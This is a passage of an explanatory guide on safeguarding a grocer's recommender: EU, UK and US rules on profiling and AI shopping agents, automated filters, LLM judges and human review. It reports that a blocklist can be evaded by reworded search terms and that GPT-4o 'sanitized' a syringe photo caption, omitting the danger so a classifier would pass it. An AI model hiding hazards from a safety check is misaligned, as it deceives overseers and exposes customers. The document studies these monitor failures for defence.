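Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily visits. Companies would mostly have to let customers turn them off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it could disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, with customers having to find and use another set of controls. The concern is reasonable, since a customer who scrolls compulsively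 may be the least likely to look for the switch. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in to such features, though respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion.

The proposal goes further on AI agents that can complete purchases. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains the proposed Article 26. The first time a customer used such an agent, she would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a price limit, or none. She could change this choice at any time. The rule would cover both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops, but not financial services.

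If the agent's provider received a payment for proposing a purchase, or had a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the customer to confirm, whatever setting she had chosen. So if a drinks company paid the grocer to promote its cola, Ruth's assistant couldn't add the cola and complete the order without asking her. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant that belongs to the shop, because the grocer profits from everything it sells. If that alone counted as a conflict, the grocer's assistant would need confirmation for every purchase. Otherwise, it could favour high-margin products as long as no supplier had paid for them.

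Confirmation also protects customers less than it seems to, because people in the permission experiment described earlier approved most of an agent's unnecessary actions. The disclosure would have to be clear about what the payment changed. Ruth wouldn't learn from "We may receive commission" that the assistant passed over a cheaper drink.

BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. CCIA objects that much of it duplicates the DSA and the GDPR, which authorities have yet to enforce consistently. Parliament and the member states can still change the text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

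### Britain, California and New York

The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed companies to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. Ministers can also specify by regulation which effects count as significant, so a reviewer should check for new regulations.

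California's rules define significant decisions by subject, as decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in these decisions. Companies already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and generally let people opt out, although in many cases they can offer an appeal to a qualified person instead.

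For a shop, the exclusions matter more than the list of significant decisions. Advertising doesn't count as a significant decision. An earlier draft covered access to essential goods, including groceries, but the final version doesn't. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law.

New York's law applies to prices rather than decisions. Since November 2025, a company that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this notice beside it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Exceptions include many financial institutions and some discounts under existing subscriptions. Ruth would learn from the notice that her data affected the price, but not whether she is paying more or less than her neighbour.

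### The tests applied to the grocer

The table shows where three of the grocer's systems would probably stand under these rules.

| | Product suggestions | Prices set by profile | Instalment credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 22 GDPR** | Usually outside | Outside unless the price effectively shuts someone out | Covers automated refusals |
| **Digital Fairness Act, as proposed** | Limits on profiled adverts | Ban on harmful prices for customers known to be minors or vulnerable | AI agent rules exclude it |
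| **UK** | Usually outside | Usually outside | Allowed with safeguards |
| **California** | Advertising excluded | Ordinary grocery prices not listed | Listed, but much lending data is exempt |
| **New York** | No pricing notice | Notice beside the price | Many lenders exempt |

Suggesting oat milk to Ruth has no significant effect, so the grocer doesn't need a person to approve it. Suggesting wine is different if the system has inferred that a customer is recovering from alcohol addiction and promotes wine because she is likely to give in. That uses knowledge of a vulnerability, and the inference may count as health data. The grocer couldn't plausibly claim that a contract to deliver groceries requires such promotions, and general acceptance of its privacy notice wouldn't count as explicit consent. The grocer should block the promotion instead of looking for a legal basis for it.

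The pricing audit found that nappy buyers paid €0.80 more per basket, or €41.60 a year at one basket a week. That difference is unlikely to shut anyone out of buying groceries, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply. The grocer would still have to disclose that it had personalised the price. If the system charged more because it had inferred a pregnancy, the grocer could also break EU equality law, which counts worse treatment because of pregnancy as sex discrimination. That law sets no minimum price difference, so an auditor who checked only whether the effect was significant enough for Article 22 would miss the discrimination, which is the most serious problem.

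The instalment offer involves two decisions, and a reviewer should test each one. The first is who sees the offer. This is advertising, but its effect could be significant if the grocer targets people who are short of money, as in the regulators' loan example, or hides cheap credit from people who qualify. The second is who gets the credit. The GDPR lists automatic refusal of credit as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers, and under *SCHUFA* the grocer may be responsible for the refusal even if a partner bank lends the money.

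The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive adds to these duties. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, and it covers many "buy now, pay later" products that earlier rules left out. Lenders must tell customers when automated processing has personalised an offer. If a lender uses it to assess whether a customer can repay, the customer can ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision. The grocer should therefore find out before launch who will answer Ruth if she asks why she was refused, and whether that person can approve the credit.

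## Choosing automated safeguards and knowing what they miss

The law lets the grocer suggest oat milk to Ruth without a person's approval, so if anything stops a dangerous suggestion from reaching her, it will usually be an automated safeguard. Automated safeguards, such as filters, limits, alerts and customer settings, work without a person judging each case, and they can stop working without anyone noticing.

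### What a good filter lets through

Suppose 60 of the grocer's 60 million daily recommendations are dangerous, and that a filter catches 90% of them but also blocks 0.1% of the safe ones.

- Dangerous and blocked: 60 × 90% = 54
- Dangerous but shown: 60 − 54 = 6
- Safe but blocked: 60,000,000 × 0.1% = about 60,000
- Share of blocked items that are dangerous: 54 ÷ 60,054 = 0.09%, or about one in 1,100

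Six a day is about 2,190 a year, which is far too many if each could put someone in hospital. Yet an employee who read 100 blocked items would have a 91% chance of finding nothing dangerous, and might conclude that the filter was useless.

Most of the 60,000 mistakes do little harm, because the system replaces the blocked product with the next one. The grocer could therefore use a much stricter filter. A filter that caught 99% of dangerous recommendations and wrongly blocked 2% of safe ones would miss fewer than one dangerous recommendation a day, and Ruth would lose fewer than one of her 30 daily recommendations. Wrong blocks do more harm when they always fall on the same products. For example, a filter could permanently hide incontinence pads and still have a very low overall rate of wrong blocks.

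The filter's log lists only what the filter blocked, so staff can't find the six misses there. They can estimate the miss rate by planting 200 dangerous recommendations in a test copy of the system. A filter that catches 90% should stop about 180 of them, give or take eight. The test covers only dangers that staff have already thought of.

### Blocked products and combinations

The simplest filter is a list of products the system must never recommend, or never show together. It is the best safeguard against a known danger, such as the chemical in the Amazon case, because it doesn't depend on a prediction.

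A blocklist misses an item that appears under another name. Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, describes a test of the search terms Instagram blocks for teenagers. By searching for simple variations of those terms, a teenager's test account still found material that Instagram meant to keep from it. Similarly, a seller could relist a blocked chemical under a new product number. The grocer should therefore block every listing for the substance, regardless of its name or product number.

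The rule also has to run last, because a recommender can have many candidate generators, and a product that staff remove from one can come back through another. A ban on a combination should account for what the customer has already bought, or the system could recommend the second product a day after she orders the first.

A list can also fail because of missing data. Suppose 600 of the grocer's 20,000 products have no allergen information. A rule that hides everything labelled "contains nuts" would still show all 600 to a customer with a nut allergy. It is clearly safer to show her only products with complete allergen information and no nuts, even though this would hide all 600, including any she could safely eat.

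Block list failures are easy to find because customers should never see a blocked product. Staff can search each day's recommendations for the blocked substance or ingredient, and any match means the rule has failed.

### Harm classifiers

A harm classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score how likely an item is to be harmful. The system blocks anything above a chosen score. Unlike a list, a classifier can catch a product or description nobody has seen before. But Herlihy and colleagues point out that classifiers make mistakes on borderline cases and on material unlike their training examples.

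A classifier can also work as intended and still miss harmful content that it wasn't built to detect. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner. The researchers looked for posts that, for example, judged people's body types or related to disordered eating. Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Deccan Chronicle, which carried the story, quotes the researchers as finding this "not necessarily surprising". The tools screened for violations of Instagram's rules, and Meta had only recently begun building a tool for this kind of content.

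So when a company says that its classifier catches 90% of harmful items, a reviewer should ask who defined "harmful".

Classifiers also deteriorate if nobody maintains them. According to Horwitz, Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its automated detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content. A sudden fall in the number of blocked items can mean either that the danger has gone or that the classifier has stopped detecting it. Staff can use the planted test to find out which.

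Language models can omit a danger from the text that a classifier checks, which Herlihy and colleagues call "sanitization". They asked GPT-4o to caption a photo of used syringes in a positive tone, and it wrote a cheerful appeal for cleaner communities that didn't mention the syringes. A classifier that read only the caption would probably have passed it. If the grocer uses a language model to write product descriptions, its classifier should also read the supplier's original text.

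### Limits on repetition

For products that do harm only in quantity, the grocer can cap how often each customer sees them.

Meta's study shows why such a limit could help. 段 reports on the Taiwanese news site cnyes that Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then sampled the posts they saw over three months. Among the 223 who said Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the posts were "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. These posts broke no rules. The study didn't show that they caused the bad feelings, and some teenagers may have looked for them. But according to the Oman Observer, the study acknowledged that vulnerable teenagers were getting "high doses" of content that Meta's advisers thought the company should limit.

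The grocer could cap slimming products at 5% of each customer's recommendations, or 45 of the 900 she sees in a month. The cap would protect people at risk without identifying them, and most other customers would never reach it. It would not protect anyone from a product that is dangerous the first time they see it.

Limits often fail because they count the wrong thing. A cap of two per page allows 20 a day if the customer opens ten pages. A cap on "slimming products" may not count meal-replacement shakes that the catalogue files under "sports nutrition". Staff can find such failures by defining the products more broadly than the rule does and checking the 1% of customers who saw the most of them.

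### Alerts on unusual totals

An alert notifies staff when a total, such as the number of alcohol recommendations per day, moves outside its normal range. Alerts work well for catching sudden faults that affect many people, such as a software update that doubles the number of wine offers overnight.

Suppose the grocer normally makes 1.2 million alcohol recommendations a day, and an alert triggers when the total changes by more than 10% from one day to the next. An error that gives 5,000 customers ten extra wine offers each adds only 50,000 recommendations, or about 4%, so it doesn't trigger the alert. Neither does growth of 1% a week, which would leave alcohol recommendations 68% higher after a year. Comparing each day with the same season a year earlier would reveal this growth. To detect the error, the grocer could track separate totals for the customers who receive the most alcohol recommendations.

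Adding more alerts produces more false alarms. If the grocer watches 500 totals and each has a 1% chance of crossing its alert threshold on an ordinary day, staff will get about five false alarms a day and may start to ignore them. An alert that hasn't triggered for a year could be working or broken. Staff can test it by raising one group's wine offers in a simulation and checking whether it triggers.

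### Buttons that let customers refuse

A setting such as "hide wine" protects a customer only if the system obeys it.

The best-known test of such controls dates from 2022. For Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned people to groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, and in a fifth it sent nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos. Compared with sending nothing, the signals prevented the following shares of bad recommendations:

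| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button is a clear promise to stop recommending a channel. Its failures are harder to dispute than failures to hide similar videos because, arguably, similarity is a matter of opinion and YouTube never promised to hide everything similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the study, reports that videos from a rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations when the button sent YouTube no feedback, and about 0.1% when it sent "Don't recommend channel". Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

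These figures describe YouTube four years ago, and such results go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly.

TikTok's "Not Interested" button performed better in a newer test. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created simulated accounts that liked a topic, then copied their viewing histories into new accounts. Because the copies started with the same history, later differences in their feeds could be traced to what each account did next. In a first experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share for an account with no known interests.

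The researchers then ran 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting in which an account began watching the topic again. Accounts that had only skipped the videos relapsed in 11 trials, meaning they got significantly more of them than a matching account that kept skipping. Accounts that had used the button relapsed in five. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them, but someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches one betting video in a weak moment probably doesn't. The simulated accounts were also more persistent than most people, and the button is hard to find, behind a long press or the "Share" menu.

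The grocer should therefore treat "hide wine" as an instruction and enforce it with a final rule that the ranking model can't override. If the setting only lowers a score, one purchase could undo it. Staff can check the rule by switching the setting on in a test account, buying a bottle of wine and confirming that the next month's recommendations contain none. Wu and colleagues criticise many existing controls as blunt on/off switches. Finer settings may suit someone who wants fewer curry kits, but a customer who wants alcohol hidden needs an on/off switch.

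The feedback control should also be easy to find. Mozilla's volunteers sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos with its one-click button and 37 without it. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded the heaviest users. Among the remaining users, the button roughly doubled the rate.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses past data to choose how strict a filter should be, so that the average loss stays below a set limit. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to unwanted videos.

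The system gives every item a score, such as its predicted relevance, and shows only items that score at least λ. A higher λ removes more items. Staff take *n* calibration cases, which are past customers whose reactions they know. Each customer's loss is the share of her recommendations that she rejected, and *R*(λ) is the average loss at a given threshold. Staff then choose the lowest λ that satisfies:

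(*n*/(*n* + 1)) × *R*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *B* is the largest possible loss and α is the level the company permits. The left side is what the average loss would be if one more customer were added with a loss of *B*. If this average is at most α, the expected loss for a new customer is also guaranteed to be at most α, provided that the new customer resembles the earlier ones.

With 999 customers, a maximum loss of 1 (she rejects everything) and a limit of 5%, the condition becomes:

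0.999 × *R*(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so *R*(λ) must not exceed about 0.049

Suppose the grocer tries three thresholds:

| λ | Observed loss *R*(λ) | Left side | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0800 | 0.0809 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.0495 | 0.0505 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.0460 | 0.0470 | Yes |

The method selects a threshold of 0.4. The middle threshold fails even though its observed loss is below 5%, because the method leaves a margin for the uncertainty in a limited sample. With only 99 customers, the margin would be wider, and a threshold would pass only if its observed loss were no more than about 4.0%.

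De Toni and colleagues used a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. About 29% of the sampled users had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once, and the researchers studied 7,601 of them. Even in this group, more than 95% flagged fewer than one in every 100 videos they saw. About 8% later saw a video they had already flagged.

The experiments covered 5,657 users and four scoring models. With every model, the method cut unwanted videos by at least the target amount. Removing low-scoring videos without replacing them left short lists and sharply reduced ranking quality. Filling the gaps with videos that the user had already seen and not flagged preserved more quality, but at first it broke the guarantee, because people sometimes flag a video only the second time they see it. Limiting the replacements to videos that the user had spent time watching restored the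 guarantee.

A grocer could fill gaps with past purchases in the same way, which would work well for Ruth's oat milk. But if a customer has stopped drinking, the system would still count the wine she used to buy as a safe replacement.

The guarantee has other limits:

- **It assumes that the future resembles the past.** A new version of the recommender or the weeks before Christmas could change what customers reject, so staff need to recalibrate the threshold.
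- **It applies to the average.** If 1% of customers rejected everything they saw and the rest rejected 4%, the average would be 4.96%, just within the limit. In the Kuaishou data, people who flagged many videos also had a disproportionate influence on the single threshold that applied to everyone.
- **It covers only what people report.** A customer who gradually drinks more cola has no reason to flag it, so her loss counts as zero.
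- **It needs too much data for rare dangers.** To guarantee an average of at most one dangerous recommendation in 10 million, the grocer would need about 10 million calibration cases without a single dangerous one. It has 2 million customers.

The method is therefore useful for limiting irritations, such as repeated recommendations of products people have rejected, but it can't show that a recommender is safe.

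### Why safeguards share blind spots

On Kuaishou, watch time followed the same pattern for flagged videos as for other videos. A recommender trained on watch time would not learn to avoid the flagged videos, and an alert based on watch time would not detect them.

Any safeguard that learns from the recommender's signals has this weakness. In the cola example, a classifier that learns from ignored recommendations would classify cola as safe, an alert for falling sales would not trigger, and a threshold based on rejections would not block it. A manager would see three safeguards agree, but all three would rely on the same incomplete record.

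Overlap in what the safeguards miss matters even when each one performs well by itself. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of the grocer's 60 dangerous recommendations a day. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%, or an average of 0.6 a day. If both miss the same items, they miss six a day, and the second filter's only effect is to wrongly block more safe recommendations.

### Whether a language model can act as the reviewer

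A language model can help catch dangers that someone could spot by reading the recommendation, because it has learned from far more than the grocer's sales records. For example, it can recognise that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas when mixed, even if nobody has ever complained about them.

A reviewer model is much less help in judging what is good for a particular customer. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the viewing histories of Netflix users and asked it to explain why each person would play something from a row of titles, and why the same person would skip it. In 77% of 1,246 cases, both explanations passed a check for invented facts. A reviewer model's persuasive reasons are therefore poor evidence that its judgment is right.

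The researchers largely solved their problem by training a model on what users had done, and it then predicted engagement as well as Netflix's existing evaluation tool. That is a good result for a company that wants to predict what people will play. But the model would be circular as a safety check because it became reliable by learning from the same kind of signal as the recommender, so it would approve the cola because the customer was going to buy it.

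Models that haven't had this training can disagree about what counts as safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge a chatbot's answers to about 350 questions. The models were fairly reliable on obvious harm such as violence, but unreliable on advice in regulated areas such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe, unlike the others, and some verdicts changed when the researchers translated or reworded an answer. The six included older and smaller models, so the best current ones may do better. A grocer's hard cases are more like financial advice than violence, because whether a slimming product is suitable depends on who gets it. *SafeCRS* (2026) finds existing safety techniques insufficient for shopping and entertainment assistants that must respect an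 individual user's sensitivities.

Using several models helps less than one might expect because their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The task wasn't product safety, so the figures for a shop could differ, but a unanimous panel is still weaker evidence than it seems.

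The grocer can use its 200 planted dangers to measure how often two safeguards miss the same ones. Suppose the filter misses 20 and a language model, working separately, also misses 20. If 15 are the same, the two together miss 15 of 200, or 7.5%. At that rate, 4.5 dangerous recommendations a day would get past both, compared with 0.6 if their mistakes were unrelated. The model catches 90% of all the planted dangers but only five of the 20 that the filter misses, so staff should choose a second safeguard by how many of the first one's misses it catches.

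Staff should repeat the test after every change to the model, its instructions or the catalogue. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) argues that a model used as a judge needs new checks after launch when there are signs that its performance is drifting. The reviewer model should see the original product data and the customer's stated restrictions as well as the finished recommendation, because a positive description may omit the danger.

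### Adding evidence from outside the recommender

A language model adds general knowledge, but it can't show what happened to a customer after a purchase. The grocer needs other evidence for that, and the right source depends on the type of harm.

| Risk | Main safeguard | Evidence that doesn't come from clicks or sales |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical that people use to harm themselves | Block the substance everywhere | Injury reports and poisons specialists |
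| Food containing an allergen | Show only products with complete allergen data | Suppliers' ingredient records and laboratory tests |
| Too many slimming products | Monthly limit for every customer | Advice from people who have recovered from eating disorders |
| Wine offers to someone who has stopped drinking | A setting that the ranking model can't override | Complaints from customers who use the setting |
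| A gradual rise in sugary drinks | Alerts for the most exposed customers | Surveys about regret, alongside a holdout group |

Some of this evidence arrives slowly, and a person has to interpret much of it. But it can contradict the recommender, which another safeguard trained on clicks can't do. If the grocer has no such evidence for a serious risk, it doesn't know how much its safeguards miss, even if they produce few alerts.

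## Placing human review where it can change the result

The grocer needs people to act on injury reports, surveys and specialists' advice, but it can afford only a limited amount of their time.

Reviewing every recommendation the filter blocks would prevent hardly any harm, because the filter has already stopped them. Reviewers could only release the ones blocked by mistake. At 30 seconds each, checking 60,000 blocked recommendations a day would take 500 hours, or full-time work for more than 60 people. Reviewers can correct these mistakes much faster by checking products instead of recommendations. If the 60,000 blocks involve 300 different products, one employee can check them all in two and a half hours, and each correction applies to every customer.

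The dangers that the filter missed are among the nearly 60 million recommendations that customers saw.

### How little a clean sample proves

Suppose an employee reads 1,000 of those recommendations at random and finds nothing harmful. If a share *p* of all recommendations is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* clean reviews, the grocer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

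| Clean reviews | Working time | Highest plausible rate | Harmful recommendations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 0.3% | 180,000 |
| 60,000 | 500 hours | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 25,000 hours | One in a million | 60 |

Even after 3 million clean reviews, there could be almost 60 harmful recommendations a day. The rule also applies to subgroups, and it gives weaker assurance for small ones. If 1% of customers are at special risk, only about 30 of 3,000 random reviews will concern them. Even if all 30 are clean, up to 10% of the recommendations those customers see could be harmful.

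These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful recommendation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the grocer's reviewer notices only one harmful recommendation in three, the grocer needs 9 million reviews instead of 3 million. A larger sample would not reveal the harm in a wine offer to someone who has stopped drinking, because the reviewer cannot tell from the offer that the customer has stopped.

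The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling finds harm only after it has happened. Random review is still useful for common faults, since a fault that affects 1% of recommendations will appear about twice in a sample of 200.

### What happens when people check a machine's work

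People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. A review screen with a one-click "Approve" button and a long form for objections would probably have the same effect.

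Even expert reviewers can miss mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them.

Reviewers also miss more when there is little to find. In one part of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where 10% of the items were the kind people were looking for, individuals missed more than half of them. Pooling more people's judgments didn't help. To see why, suppose three reviewers each miss 60% of harmful items, independently of one another. A majority vote misses an item whenever at least two of them do:

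(3 × 0.6² × 0.4) + 0.6³ = 65%

The vote does worse than a single reviewer. If any one objection blocks a product, the group misses only 0.6³ = 22%, but it raises more false alarms. For serious dangers, the grocer should let any one reviewer block a product.

Green (2021) makes the broadest criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, comparing what 41 policy documents require of people with research on what people can do. In one example, London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often disagreed with risk scores, but typically in ways that made decisions worse, so frequent disagreement isn't evidence of good review. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

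Green also argues that oversight policies make a faulty system seem safe to use and shift the blame for its mistakes from the managers who chose it to the employee who approved the result. But Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. Green's criticism also applies to people judging one decision at a time. Green's proposed alternative still relies on people. Before anyone uses the system, they would have to justify it and show that any planned human review works.

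### The experiment with hiring and lending professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the people they chose performed well or repaid more.

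Some professionals received no AI advice. Others received advice from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Without advice, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into a bias against women with the generic one. The generic system also led them to choose fewer Italians.

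Yet the bankers followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Those who had the generic system chose applicants who repaid 109.8 points on average, compared with 109.1 for bankers without AI. If they had always followed its advice, the figure would have been 119.8. That gap may be overstated, because the researchers didn't check the system on a separate set of applicants. Still, these bankers gained almost nothing from the system's accuracy and adopted some of its bias.

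In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that participants showed reluctance to follow algorithms rather than automation bias. In a University of Washington laboratory study, by contrast, people's hiring decisions mirrored the AI's bias, according to a trade-press report titled *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Reviewers can evidently fail by trusting a system too much or too little, and a company can't assume it knows which will happen. It can't find out by asking them either, because people in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

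### How much of this applies to a shop

The findings apply most directly to the grocer's store card and delivery job, where a reviewer would also be choosing between people, and less directly to groceries. A model with a year of Ruth's orders can predict whether she would enjoy a curry kit at least as well as any person can, so a reviewer who overrules it on taste will usually make her page worse. But an employee can check whether a product contains nuts, a fact the model may not have. This check is easier than predicting who will repay a loan, although the doctors were also looking for factual errors and missed most of them.

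Two findings suggest that review could be weaker in a shop than in hiring or lending. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants were readier to accept AI support for trivial decisions, and nearly every decision a grocery reviewer sees is trivial. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the project, also reports that professionals often put their company's interests before fairness. A reviewer at the grocer may likewise favour sales. The percentages from hiring and lending don't measure how many dangerous products a shop's reviewers would miss, but they are a good reason not to assume that the number would be small.

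### Four kinds of review compared

A reviewer can change 60 million recommendations a day by rejecting a ranking formula, but only one item on one customer's page by rejecting a single recommendation. The table compares four ways to use people's time, with costs taken from the grocer's plan below.

| Kind of review | Cost | Speed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the objective and sensitive segments | About 6 hours a week | Before customers are affected | A formula that ignores health, or a label nobody should act on | Effects that nobody foresees |
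| Inspecting high-risk products and customer groups | About 14 hours a week | Days or weeks | Dangerous combinations and gradual overconsumption | Risks outside the chosen categories |
| Investigating complaints | About 10 hours a week | Hours, but after the harm | Dangers nobody thought to look for | Harm that customers don't notice or report |
| Stopping the system or restoring an earlier version | Minutes of work, plus lost sales | Minutes | Nothing by itself | Harm that has already happened |

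People approving an objective need to see its effects as well as its formula. For a new version of the drinks ranking, staff could compare the 20 drinks that the old and new formulas show most often. If the number of sugary drinks rises from six to 14, a manager has to justify the increase before launch. The people who approve objectives should also approve each new customer segment that marketing staff want to use. They can approve a segment such as "cat owner" in a few seconds, but marketing staff should have to state a purpose for using one such as "probably pregnant".

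None of these methods replaces the others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25. When it flagged all of the errors it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. The combined method depended less on the AI because people could find errors it had missed. The simulation uses assumed rates, and payment errors are much more common than dangerous recommendations, so the grocer's review of unflagged items will work only where staff have a reason to look.

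### What a reviewer needs

EU law already treats token human involvement as no involvement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) explains what reviewers need for their involvement to be meaningful, and most of it depends on their employer.

The reviewer needs information that the recommender lacks or ignores. For a slimming product, that means the number of similar products the customer has seen in recent months, any complaints and the supplier's original description. The reviewer doesn't need the customer's name. The screen should hide the system's verdict until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, since the EDPS notes that this can reduce automation bias.

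Reviewers need enough time for each case. Thirty seconds may be enough to review a pair of cleaning products, but not a year of someone's alcohol purchases. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories. Staff could overrule it, but heavy workloads and poor guidance made this difficult. The grocer should set a maximum number of cases per shift. If a backlog builds up, the grocer should delay the next release rather than shorten each review.

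**Competence.** Reviewers need expertise, such as the pharmacist's, and practice on the system's past failures. Seeing real mistakes in training makes people less likely to trust the system blindly.

**Authority.** In Poland, some local managers discouraged or prohibited staff from overruling the system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a formal power to halt the entire system ("stop the line") without risk of reprisal. The checklist is for EU institutions, but a shop can adopt the same rule.

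**Independence from sales targets.** Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many notices went out without proper review. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the grocer's sales loses money whenever she removes a popular product, so neither she nor her manager should have a sales target.

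An auditor can test most of these conditions in an afternoon by sitting beside a reviewer, timing how long she spends on each case, and asking when she last stopped something and what happened to her afterwards.

### The grocer's review plan

The EDPS accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk systems, so the plan skips human review of low-risk recommendations, such as biscuits, and concentrates on cases where a reviewer can improve the result. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of the share of decision logs to sample. For the grocer, that would mean reviewing 6 million recommendations a day, which would take 50,000 hours, so the plan uses much smaller samples and chooses most of them by risk.

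| Who | What they review | How often | What triggers a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of product, safety and data protection | Objective, ranking formula, assistant's instructions and sensitive segments | Before every change | Any one of the three refuses |
| Pharmacist and product safety staff | New sets beside the 400 hazardous products, and products the filter blocks | Sets daily, blocked products weekly | A set could help someone harm themselves or others |
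| Customer analyst | 50 anonymised histories from the customers most exposed to alcohol, slimming products or sugary drinks | Weekly | Sharp increases are at least 25% more common than in the holdout group |
| Complaints investigator | Reports of injury, allergic reactions and ignored settings | The same day | The system showed a product that a filter or setting should have hidden |
| Trained reviewer | 200 random recommendations | Daily | Three show the same fault |
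| Duty engineer | Alerts and requests to stop | At any hour | Any reviewer above asks for one |

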